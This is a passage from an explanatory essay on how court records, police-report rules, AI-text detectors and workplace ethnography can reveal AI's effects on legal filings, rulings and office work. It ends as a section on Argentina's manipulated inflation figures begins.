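If the series caused a quarter of the improvement and one investigation in ten succeeds like this, the return is 140 × 0.25 × 0.1, or $3.50 per dollar spent. Investigations would still pay for themselves as long as the product of those two fractions is above 1/140, or about 0.7 per cent. Hamilton's figure is therefore a poor guide to what an average investigation returns, but such work can be worth more than it costs even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. The figure may also be too low in one respect, because it counts only the first year's benefits.

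The *Post* received very little of that money. People who escaped being shot because of its reporting do not know it, and residents benefited whether or not they bought a copy. Newspapers therefore produce less investigative reporting than is worthwhile for society, and a publisher short of money may cut it before the sports pages. The *Southern Illinoisan* could not take one of its three news reporters off daily work for eight months, however much the region stood to gain.

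Hamilton's method works best when an investigation prevents deaths, because governments have a standard way of putting a monetary value on those. The insurer's memo would be much harder to value. Some claimants might win back payments they had wrongly lost, and Hamilton could count those. But there is no accepted way to price what the public would learn, which is that a model, and whoever sets its thresholds, had taken over decisions everyone thought people were making.

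## Court records as AI enters filings, police reports and rulings

A reporter who wants an insurer's internal memo needs an employee willing to leak it, but a court can order the insurer to hand it over. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, and can question witnesses under oath. People who lie under oath or destroy evidence risk punishment. Each side also has a strong reason to look for the other's errors, because finding one may win the case.

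In 2023 a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Meta had to produce internal messages in which employees discussed downloading books from LibGen, an online library of pirated books, and one of them felt uneasy about doing it on a company laptop. According to a memo, the team could use LibGen after somebody had taken the question to "MZ", presumably Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta asked the court to keep some of this material secret, but the judge refused in January 2025, concluding that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets. The authors lost their main copyright claim that June, but the public still learned who had made the decision.

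A court file is only as reliable as the documents in it, and AI now helps write many of them, including some rulings.

### Police reports and transcripts

Prosecutors rely on police reports when deciding whether to charge someone. Since 2024 Axon, a maker of body cameras, has sold Draft One, a tool that turns audio from an officer's camera into a draft report for the officer to edit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon had designed the tool not to keep the draft, so nobody could tell which sentences in the final report came from the officer.

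California responded with SB 524, in force since January 2026. Under Penal Code section 13663, a police report written wholly or partly with AI must name every AI program used and state prominently, on each page or in the body, that AI helped to write it. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the tool and which recordings the tool drew on.

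A defence lawyer with the draft, the final report and the recording can check every step the AI took. The report can then come from a non-AI channel in the weak sense. Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* quotes the head of the California Public Defenders Association, who wanted this audit trail because police accounts too often become "the default truth" despite their errors.

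The law has some gaps. An early version before the California Legislature would have required agencies to keep every draft, but the final version requires them to keep only the first. The log must identify the recordings, but the section does not specify how long the agency must keep those recordings. AWAttorneys' *SB 524* points out that the law does not cover every use of AI. It applies to tools that draft a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot may well fall outside it. A signature is also weak protection if officers approve drafts as routinely as the insurer's claims officer confirms her model's recommendations.

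There is little good evidence about AI transcription in courtrooms. In the closest study, from 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1 per cent of the clips they tested. It did so more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder, partly because they pause for longer. Newer tools probably make fewer such errors. Human transcripts can be poor too. When Taylor Jones and colleagues tested court reporters in Philadelphia on recordings of African American English, the reporters got only about 60 per cent of the sentences entirely right. If a court keeps the audio, someone else can correct the transcript, whether a person or an AI tool made it.

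### Complaints from people without lawyers

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and which law the defendant broke. Writing one used to be too hard for most people without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners and organised mass litigation. People represented themselves in around 11 per cent of cases for about two decades, and in 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of cases with lawyers stayed the same, the number without them rose by about 63 per cent.

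*The New Pro Se* (2026) reports almost the same rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent, in about 2.8 million filings. Both studies use federal filing data for overlapping years, so their agreement is better evidence that they counted correctly than that AI caused the rise.

The types of case affected give some support to the idea that AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy found it in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. They found essentially no increase in patent and securities cases, which need long expert work. But everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group without access, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown causation.

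They also tested for AI text directly by running Pangram, the detector from the newspaper audit, on 1,600 complaints filed between 2019 and 2026. The share it flagged rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026. If they sampled about 200 complaints from each year, the latest figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often flag writing by people whose first language isn't English, a group that includes many people who represent themselves. It also cites a study in which one detector's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent after the AI text was paraphrased. Shah and Levy partly answer the first objection. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before AI tools were common, so its false-positive rate on such documents was probably below 0.7 per cent.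 But that test covers only people who sued in those years, and the rate could now be higher if chatbots have encouraged more people with limited English to sue. Paraphrasing would instead cause the detector to miss AI text, making 18 per cent an underestimate.

A chatbot that can draft a complaint gives more power to someone whose insurer has rejected a claim. The federal filing fee is $405, far less than most lawyers would charge to bring a case. The benefit to anyone trying to learn about the insurer is less certain, because the chatbot may replace the claimant's own description with standard phrases or add details that sound plausible. The complaint is only an allegation, which the claimant will have to support with documents and sworn testimony if the case continues. But many cases end before anyone testifies, and then the complaint may be the fullest account in the file.

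The extra cases also take up judges' time. Cases with self-represented parties were not finishing any faster, and by the second quarter of 2025 the number of motions, responses and orders per court in the first 180 days of these cases was 158 per cent above the pre-AI average. Congress has barely increased the number of judges, so each judge has more to read and more reason to try an AI tool.

### Calibrating a detector for legal writing

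Shah and Levy studied federal courts, but more than 90 per cent of civil cases are in state and local ones. A Stanford University team has since examined complaints from four state courts in *Detection Objection*, which is summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. In Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, the share is similar in San Francisco, and the figures exclude debt collection cases. Many people who work in AI live in these two counties, so the national share may be lower.

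The same team showed how easily such a number can be wrong. One detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. A detector typically gives each document a score, and the user chooses the score above which it counts as AI-written. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which leave a detector fewer differences to detect between human and AI text. If human and AI complaints get similar scores, a small change in the cut-off will reclassify a large share of them. Companies may also have trained their detectors on very little legal text.

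The researchers needed legal documents of known origin to choose sensible settings. They took known AI filings from a database of cases in which judges had criticised someone for citing fictitious material, and human-written filings from before ChatGPT. Their method, ScoreMix, estimates what share of new filings look more like the AI group than the older one. A simpler correction, which also applies to AI agents in survey panels, shows why this helps.

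Suppose a lenient setting flags 60 per cent of new complaints, 40 per cent of old ones and 95 per cent of the known AI filings. The estimated AI share is (60 − 40)/(95 − 40), or about 36 per cent. Suppose a strict setting flags 21 per cent of new complaints, 1 per cent of old ones and 56 per cent of the known AI filings. The estimate is then (21 − 1)/(56 − 1), which is the same share, even though the raw results differ by 39 points.

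The correction is reliable only if the two comparison groups are representative. Filings with invented cases come from people who did not check their work, and a careful lawyer who edits an AI draft may produce a filing that looks more like the older ones. The estimate would then be too low, and the Stanford team describes it as conservative. It could instead be too high if people now write more like chatbots after reading so much of their output.

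Shah and Levy and the Stanford team both depend on filings from before ChatGPT. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test for software that looks for false citations, also uses court briefs from before 2022 to reduce the risk of including AI text. Courts kept these documents for legal reasons, but they now also serve as a large archive of writing that is almost certainly human. The archive becomes less useful as laws and legal language change, and it is now hard to add newer documents with confidence that people wrote them.

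As with newspaper articles, a detector's label on a single filing is weak evidence, but lawyers have started to use detectors on each other's filings. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), relaying a report by 404 Media, describes a Texas voter-fraud case in which government lawyers submitted Pangram results to argue that the defence was relying on AI. Some of the defence filings had already disclosed AI use, as a new local rule requires. An honest disclosure is better evidence than a score from a detector that nobody has calibrated on similar documents.

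AI seems unlikely to have caused the 2023 rise in state civil cases. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that these cases rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes, and suggests AI as a possible reason. But Pangram flagged only 1 per cent of federal complaints in 2023, while state cases rose by about 11 per cent. Contract cases include debt collection, where companies file in bulk through their own lawyers, and a return to normal business after the pandemic could explain much of the increase.

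### Invented citations

The database behind the Stanford study belongs to Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He records court decisions worldwide that deal with false material generated by AI, usually citations of nonexistent cases. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives an early total of 712 decisions, about 90 per cent from 2025. By April 2026 there were more than 1,200, some 800 from American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). One federal court had ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in penalties and costs.

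The total includes only false material that somebody noticed and a judge then wrote about. It would grow if lawyers became more careless or if their opponents became more suspicious. It could fall even as AI spreads, because better models invent fewer cases. A false citation is one of the easiest AI errors to prove, since anyone with access to a legal database can look for the case. It is much harder to notice that a model has left out a real precedent that would have helped the other side.

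*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, considers whether software could take over checking citations. A program can check whether a cited case exists by looking it up in a database, so it need not make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the brief. But judging whether the case supports the lawyer's argument requires interpretation, and a second AI model may well share the first one's errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* tests for both kinds of error using 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty.

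For now, much of the checking for AI errors in court filings is done by opponents, who don't need to be powerful to do it. In North Carolina, a retired Air Force colonel who is also a lawyer represented himself against the US Defense Department in a dispute over access to weight-loss drugs. He told the court that the government's brief contained invented quotations and misstated several rulings. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* reports that the judge later heard confirmation that the government's lawyer had used AI. But most people who represent themselves have no legal training and would be less likely to spot a false quotation in a government brief.

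### How many judges use AI

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to 502 randomly chosen federal judges, out of 1,738 (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who replied, more than 60 per cent had used an AI tool in their work and 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research. About a third allowed their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it and almost a quarter had no official policy.

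However, 390 of the 502 judges did not reply. Sixty-nine respondents had used AI, so the true share for all 502 could range from 14 per cent, if no non-respondents had used it, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. It is probably far from both extremes. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, while others may have been reluctant to admit using it, particularly as two colleagues had been publicly embarrassed over AI only two months earlier. Six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts.

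Some judges may also use AI without realising it. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, forbids his staff to use generative AI for research or drafting. But in a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) noted that ordinary research tools now have AI built in and that the supplier of his citation checker also uses AI. His clerks must verify the checker's results. Few judges' offices could still meet the strict definition of a non-AI channel.

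### Two withdrawn orders

Neals wrote that letter because of an opinion he issued on 30 June 2025, in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. An intern had used ChatGPT for the research, against the rules of both the judge and the intern's law school, and an early draft went out before the usual review. Three weeks later the company's lawyers told the court about the errors. According to Grassley (2025), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that its sources did not contain. It also cited rulings for quotations that were not in them and reported that judges had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed.

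Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers' letter and replaced it in August. By then, investors suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited the faulty version to support their own case. Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* reports that the investors withdrew the citation after the defence lawyers objected. Courts treat earlier rulings as authority, so an error in one ruling can spread to others.

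In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and universities. Wingate wrote that the clerk had used it only to compile public information from the case file. The order, dated 20 July 2025, named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case. It also quoted phrases that do not appear in the law and cited sworn statements from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist".

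The state's lawyers reported the errors within two days. Wingate's court then replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and refused to restore the first one to the public record. The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the news outlet Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month.

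On 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cancelled Wingate's later injunction against the law and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. It imposed no penalty. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, adds that the court used ten pages of its opinion to tell the new judge how to interpret the law, so AI errors were not the only disagreement. One of the three appeals judges joined only the final paragraph, which cancels the injunction and reassigns the case.

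In both cases the losing side's lawyers found the errors first, because they had a reason to read the ruling closely and knew what their own documents said. Both early drafts had gone out without the judges' own review. The courts as a whole do not know how common such incidents are. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) quotes the administrative office's admission that it does not systematically track them. A random-sample audit of the citations in rulings would give courts an estimate.

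Both judges have since tightened their procedures. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Wingate now requires a second independent review and a printed copy of every cited case with the final draft. The printouts should keep invented cases out of rulings, but they would do less to reveal when a model supplied the reasoning in a ruling that cites only real cases. That is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

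### Access to the files

The public could examine the two faulty orders only because the opposing lawyers had attached copies to their own filings. In the Mississippi case, the appeals court called itself "lucky" that the state had done so. In New Jersey, Neals said he had removed the opinion so nobody would rely on it, and that the clerk's office keeps a copy under its retention rules. A better practice would be to leave a withdrawn ruling on the public record with a clear warning on every page.

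Senator Grassley also complained that the replacement opinion never mentioned the earlier version, and Judge Neals replied that a footnote on page 10 does. The opinion is public, so anyone can check.

Federal court files are available online through PACER, which charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. Opinions are free, and users whose charges total $30 or less in a quarter pay nothing. Buying all 1,600 complaints in Shah and Levy's sample would have cost at most $4,800. Their data suggest about 210,000 federal civil cases a year, excluding prisoners' cases, so a full year's complaints would cost up to $630,000. A university could afford the sample but would struggle to buy every complaint each year.

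Shah and Levy took their complaints from RECAP, a free archive run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. When a user of RECAP's browser extension buys a document from PACER, the extension adds a copy to the archive. The archive can therefore preserve a ruling that a judge later removes, if a user downloaded it in time. But it holds more of the documents that lawyers, reporters and researchers wanted to read, so a random sample from RECAP is not a random sample of all complaints. For activity within cases, Shah and Levy had full feeds from only 54 of the 94 federal district courts, though these covered about 80 per cent of the self-represented cases.

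State courts have no single equivalent. Prices and online access vary by state and often by county, and some files can be read only at the courthouse. This makes the records of everyday disputes over rent, debts and wages the hardest to study in bulk.

### Disputes that leave no public record

Most civil cases settle, often on terms that forbid both sides to discuss them. A company that expects embarrassing documents to come out has a reason to settle first. Even when a case continues, the parties usually agree to keep what they exchange in discovery confidential, and the public sees only the documents someone files with the court. A judge can seal those too, as Meta wanted.

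Many disputes never reach court because a contract requires arbitration, a private hearing that usually produces no public file. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the trade unions, estimated in 2018 that more than half of non-union private-sector workers in America had signed away their right to sue their employer. Companies put similar clauses in their contracts with customers, including the terms of many AI products. If a firm replaced its managers' judgement with a model and staff challenged the results in arbitration, the evidence might never become public.

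Other people never complain. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has found that Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appeal fewer than 1 per cent of rejected claims. When people do sue, the law may block most of their case. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm to cut short care for elderly people. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides who gets care. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those about breach of contract to continue.

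The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often something happens, because so few people sue. Ten cases against one insurer and none against another may mean only that the second has stricter arbitration clauses. Court files are much better at showing how a particular decision came about and who approved it.

Court records may show nothing when someone loses influence without losing money. American courts generally require a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury that the law recognises. The claims officer has lost no pay, and she has no legal right to the decisions she used to make. A rejected claimant's lawyer might one day question her under oath, but until then somebody would have to watch her work to learn how it had changed.

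## An eight-month ethnography of a technology company

The most direct way to learn how the claims officer's job has changed is to watch her do it. Ethnography is the long observation of people in their own setting. The researcher sits near the officer's desk for months, goes to her meetings and has lunch with her colleagues. Anthropologists developed the method in villages, and sociologists later used it in factories, hospitals and police stations. It suits the study of power because the researcher doesn't need to know in advance what to ask. Survey designers would learn whether officers still overrule the model only if they thought to ask about it.

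### From field notes to a finding

The original record is a field note. During the day the ethnographer jots down what people do and say. The same evening she writes the jottings up in full, keeping what she saw apart from what she thinks it means. A note on the claims officer might record that she handled 31 cases before lunch, confirmed the model's recommendation in all of them and opened the file in four. It might also record the officer's remark that agreeing is quicker than writing a justification.

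After a few weeks the researcher rereads her notes and codes them, giving the same label to passages that seem alike. She compares the passages under each label and writes short memos about what they have in common. She also looks for people who don't fit the pattern, such as an officer who overrules the model daily. The results change what she watches next and what she asks in interviews. If the pattern holds up, it becomes a finding, which here might be that officers stopped overruling the model because disagreeing took time, although nobody had forbidden it.

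### What Ye and Ranganathan found

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor there, studied a US technology company with 200 employees that had given its staff broad access to generative AI. Ye described the work in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business. Ye was on site regularly for eight months, watching how people arranged their days, moved between tasks and fitted AI into their routines, and listening to how they talked about it in meetings. She also conducted more than 40 interviews across departments, asking people to describe their work, what they now attempted that they would not have tried before, and how they felt at the end of the day.

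The researchers had no hypothesis about whether AI would reduce work or add to it. Ye observed that people were working faster, on more kinds of task and for more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so", which didn't match the usual account of AI saving time.

This happened in three ways. People took on work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They also sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the natural pauses in the day disappeared. And they kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

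A contrast within the interviews surprised Ye most. People described momentum and new abilities when they talked about a particular moment of working with AI, but some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back over their work as a whole. A questionnaire about only particular moments, or only work as a whole, would have missed this contrast.

The evidence that AI caused the change is weaker than the evidence that people were working this way. Employees already had the tools when Ye observed them, so the comparison with earlier working habits rests largely on their memories. The study had no similar company without AI for comparison. A growing business or a fear of layoffs could also make people work through lunch. The research was still in progress when Ye and Ranganathan described it, and Ye did not say how many employees showed each pattern.

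### What logs and surveys would have shown

Software logs would have recorded part of this. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, studied 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), the average working day of AI users spanned 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 for non-users. Heavy users switched between applications about 15 per cent more often than non-users. They worked for 38 minutes at a time without interruption, compared with 48 for light users.

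These figures, which come from hundreds of companies, fit Ye's account of longer, more broken-up days. They don't show that AI lengthened anyone's day, since people who already work long hours may be keener to adopt it. They also don't show why people's days look this way. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, gives a simple example of data that shows a pattern but not its cause. A childcare company could see from its website data that many parents looked at its services and few enrolled, but investigating what put them off required an anthropologist to observe parents at home.

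The same logs can also support a positive reading. In another report, ActivTrak classed 75 per cent of employees as having healthy work patterns, the highest level in three years, and put burnout risk at only 5 per cent. It also recorded a 46 per cent rise in productive hours on Saturdays. An employee who sends a prompt on a Saturday adds to those hours whether she is enjoying herself or afraid of falling behind.

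Survey results are more favourable still. LSE's *AI boosts productivity by the equivalent of one workday per week* (2025) reports that, among nearly 3,000 workers, those who used AI saved an average of 7.5 hours a week. Royle (2026) describes a survey for the video-call company Zoom in which 76 per cent of AI users said they saved at least half an hour a day, and most used the time to step away from their desks. Fortune (2026), by contrast, reports that ActivTrak found no type of activity in which AI saved its users time.

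Both kinds of evidence could be accurate. A worker who finishes a report in one hour instead of three has saved two hours, even if she then spends them on a task she would once have left to someone else. If a person saved 7.5 hours a week and AI lengthened her day by 48 minutes, the smallest gap in ActivTrak's figures, she would have filled the saved time with other work and worked four more hours that week. Most surveys measure the time saved but not how workers used it.

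The AI supplier's records have a different gap. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat logs with a national survey of workers and found that measures built on logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities common to many occupations. If a designer asks for some code, the log may record a programming task, but it will not show that an engineer used to do this work or now has to check the designer's attempt.

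Productivity figures could be the most misleading. Suppose output per employee rises by a share g while actual hours rise by a share h. A company that divides output by contracted hours will report growth of g, but the true growth in output per hour is:

(1 + g)/(1 + h) − 1

If output rises by 15 per cent and people quietly work 10 per cent longer, the company reports a gain of 15 per cent. Output per hour has risen by 4.5 per cent, and the rest of the gain comes from unpaid time.

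### Who controls working time

No manager at the company Ye studied seems to have ordered the extra work, so there was no instruction for a union to oppose or a lawyer to request. Ye is concerned that once people have shown what they can do, expectations may rise to match and voluntary effort may become the standard. Control over working time would then have moved to the employer without anyone deciding that it should. Ye presents this as a risk, and the study does not establish that it had happened.

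The sociologist Michael Burawoy saw something similar in the 1970s, when he spent ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago engine factory. *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) describes how workers there turned their production quotas into a game and worked hard because they wanted to win it. AI may be giving office workers the same kind of game.

However, AI can also help workers keep time for themselves. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) studied 1,250 interviews about people's work, conducted by Anthropic's AI interviewer. They found that professionals care about whose views a text expresses and who can stand behind it, but readily hide how much labour went into it. If a manager can't tell that a report took twenty minutes, the employee has some control over the time saved. That would fit the Zoom survey, and it suggests that whether workers keep the time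 depends on whether managers find out.

The burden may also fall unevenly. Husler's *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women* reports on two workshops that a Notre Dame and IBM ethics laboratory held in July 2026. The workshops can suggest such a pattern, but two are too few to measure it.

### Gillian Tett and the credit derivatives market

The best-known claim that fieldwork revealed a shift in power before statistics did concerns the 2008 financial crash. Gillian Tett trained as an anthropologist and did fieldwork in Soviet Tajikistan before becoming a reporter at the *Financial Times*. She wrote about credit derivatives, contracts that let a bank pass on the risk that borrowers will not repay. Small specialist teams in the big banks had gained control over much of the world's lending risk. They earned so much that their own banks' risk departments could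 not restrain them, and hardly anyone outside understood what they did.

In *Silos and silences* (2010), Tett traces the reporting to a thought experiment in 2004. She imagined how an anthropologist from outside would map financial activity, and compared that map with what newspapers covered. Shares got extensive coverage, while debt and derivatives, which were growing fast and earning the banks large profits, got almost none. Of 116 million articles in a media database from January 2000 to July 2007, fewer than 200 mentioned structured investment vehicles, the funds in which the crisis broke out that summer.

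At a bankers' conference in Nice, Tett noticed that people talked about money without mentioning a human being. According to *A plea for engagement* (Berrett, 2010), she was convinced by 2006 that there would be a great blow-up. The Bank for International Settlements published totals for the derivatives market, but these did not show which banks were exposed to one another. The European Central Bank and the Banque de France did not publish detailed reviews until 2009.

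Tett's training probably influenced where she looked, but much of the rest was ordinary journalism. Banks kept reporters at a distance, and she did not spend months beside a trading desk. Her team rang brokers for their guesses about the size of the market, and uneasy bankers sent anonymous emails. In an interview, *Great tragedy of anthropology* (Caliskan, 2022), she says that studying anthropology puts a "chip in your brain" that helps you see the world better. She was already linking her fieldwork to banking in January 2008, when *Anthropologist* (lorenz, 2008) quoted her doing so, but by then the credit markets had been in trouble for six months.

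Other people gave warnings without doing fieldwork. A review by the IMF's evaluation office lists the economist Raghuram Rajan's 2005 warning that bankers' pay was pushing the system towards more risk, and papers by Claudio Borio and colleagues from 2002 and 2003. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, reviewing Tett's book in the London Review of Books, describes an auditor who found a central flaw while checking the tables for one mortgage security. The auditor used the loan data for another security by mistake, and the numbers still matched almost perfectly. Rating agencies assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between such securities. The auditor came to fear that in a crisis it would be close to 1, and they would all fail together.

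Annelise Riles, an anthropologist who did fieldwork in the derivatives markets, is a stronger example of ethnography itself. CounterPunch's *How Will Gillian Tett Connect With the Natives of the US Left?* (2011) quotes her recollection that around 2002 she and her husband, also an ethnographer of finance, joked that they would not put a penny of their own money in those markets. She did not press the point in public because she felt unable to counter the enthusiasm of economists, business schools and regulators. She recalled this after the crash, and the private joke was not a forecast. But if her memory is right, she had detected the problem years ahead through long observation and failed only to make it public. Tett may have contributed more by having a newspaper to publish her observations in than by seeing more than other people did.

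### The dispute over AI in qualitative analysis

Coding notes and interviews can take a researcher months, while a language model can do it in minutes. Researchers now disagree heatedly about whether to use one for this. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter published on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries. In reflexive research, the analyst treats her own background and reactions as part of the analysis and does not aim for codes that any two people would assign identically.

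The letter calls generative AI "inappropriate in all phases" of such analysis. Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* quotes this phrase to attack it. Glessmer (2026), who welcomed the letter, lists its three grounds: AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research should remain a human practice, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it.

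Several replies accept some of the worries but not the ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that those who reject AI outright misunderstand how researchers already use it, and that rejection could cut researchers off from developments elsewhere. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's concerns about meaning and bias, but distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis in which a person keeps the authority to decide what the material means. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, add that generative AI is not a single method, and that scholars can inspect and configure many of the models themselves.

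The dispute is mostly about whether AI can interpret meaning. Experiments can't easily settle this, because reflexive researchers don't believe there is one correct reading to compare the model's answer with. If interpreting meaning requires living among other people, a language model can't do it by definition, however useful its codes are.

Human analysis can be a valuable independent check even if the letter is wrong that only people can interpret meaning, because a model that codes field notes as well as an experienced ethnographer may still share blind spots with the AI tools her readers use. Even if the letter is right, a particular ethnographer may still misread her notes.

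This second argument does not require a ban, but it does make the order of work important, because an analyst who sees the model's themes first may stop looking for others. She could code the notes herself and then ask a model to search for passages that contradict her. With an open model, other researchers could repeat that search exactly. The study could still serve as a non-AI channel in the weak sense, provided she wrote the notes herself and kept them. Ethnographic notes are harder to reanalyze than survey answers, though, because the ethnographer also remembers tones of voice and glances she never wrote down, and promises of confidentiality often stop her from sharing the notes.

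### What the fieldwork costs

Researchers rarely publish the cost of an ethnography. The estimate below, for a study like Ye and Ranganathan's, assumes two days a week on site for eight months, or about 70 days.

| Task | Researcher-months |
|---|---|
| Negotiating access and ethical approval | 1 |
| Observation on site | 3 |
| Writing up field notes | 2–3 |
| 40 interviews, at a day each with preparation and transcripts | 2 |
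| Coding, analysis and writing | 6–9 |
| A senior colleague's time | 1–2 |
| Total | 15–20 |

At $8,000 a month for pay, tuition and overheads, 15 to 20 months of work costs between $120,000 and $160,000. The same money would buy roughly 800 to 1,100 interviews for the Current Population Survey. AI transcription might save a few weeks, but the researcher spends most of the time at the company and thinking about what happened there.

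### Single sites, slow results and permission to watch

All that money buys knowledge of one company. Even if Ye and Ranganathan had picked it at random, one positive case would say little about how common the pattern is. If n randomly chosen companies all show a pattern, the lowest share of companies consistent with that result at the usual 95 per cent level is:

0.05^(1/n)

The answer is 5 per cent for one company and 74 per cent for ten. Studying ten would take 150 to 200 researcher-months and cost $1.2 million to $1.6 million. It would be cheaper to turn the finding into survey questions, such as whether people now do tasks that a colleague used to do, and ask them of a probability sample.

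The observer can also change what she observes. People may behave better at first when someone is watching, though few could keep that up for eight months. Asking employees to reflect on how their days had changed may have made some of them notice a strain they would otherwise have ignored. Long contact can also make an observer sympathetic to the people she studies. In *Safer than Safe*, a draft of his review, MacKenzie considers whether Tett had "gone native" among the J.P. Morgan bankers she admired, and decides that she had not. But he had met many of the same people, so his judgement was not fully independent of hers.

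Even someone at the next desk can miss a coworker's AI use. *Configuration Work* (2025) describes workers who hide or play down their use of chatbots, especially when company rules are unclear or strict. Under its protocol, which takes six to eight months, researchers invite people to a studio outside the workplace, where they can speak openly and repeat their usual tasks.

Slow results are a particular problem in studying AI, because after eight months of observation and perhaps a year of analysis and review, the employees may be using quite different tools. Ye and Ranganathan dealt with this by describing their findings while the research was still in progress, which gave readers an early warning but less detail to judge it by.

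The hardest limit is that the people under study usually decide whether the researcher gets in. An employer that is proud of its AI tools has more reason to agree than one that has quietly taken decisions away from its staff. Interviews have the same weakness if the researcher depends on the company. *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews by Anthropic's economists at 58 businesses that use Claude. The economists heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring, not an especially flattering result for a firm that sells AI. Still, the sample would not have included a business that had tried Claude and given it up.

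Burawoy got round the problem by taking a job in the factory. A researcher who did that at the insurer today would probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and many university ethics boards would object if she concealed her purpose. She could instead find current and former claims officers through a union and talk to them at home. She would not need the insurer's permission for that, but she would have to rely on what the officers told her instead of watching them work.

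## Argentina's inflation figures and the independent price indexes

In 2007, Argentina's government took over the national statistics institute, INDEC, which for almost nine years published inflation figures that were far too low. INDEC used no AI, so its index met the strict definition of a non-AI channel, while one of the independent indexes that exposed it was produced largely by a computer program.

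### How the government took over the index

A consumer price index tracks the cost of what a typical household buys. Collectors record prices in the same shops each month, and statisticians weight each price change by the product's share of household spending. Argentine inflation passed 12 per cent in 2005, and the government responded with price controls and boycotts of retailers.

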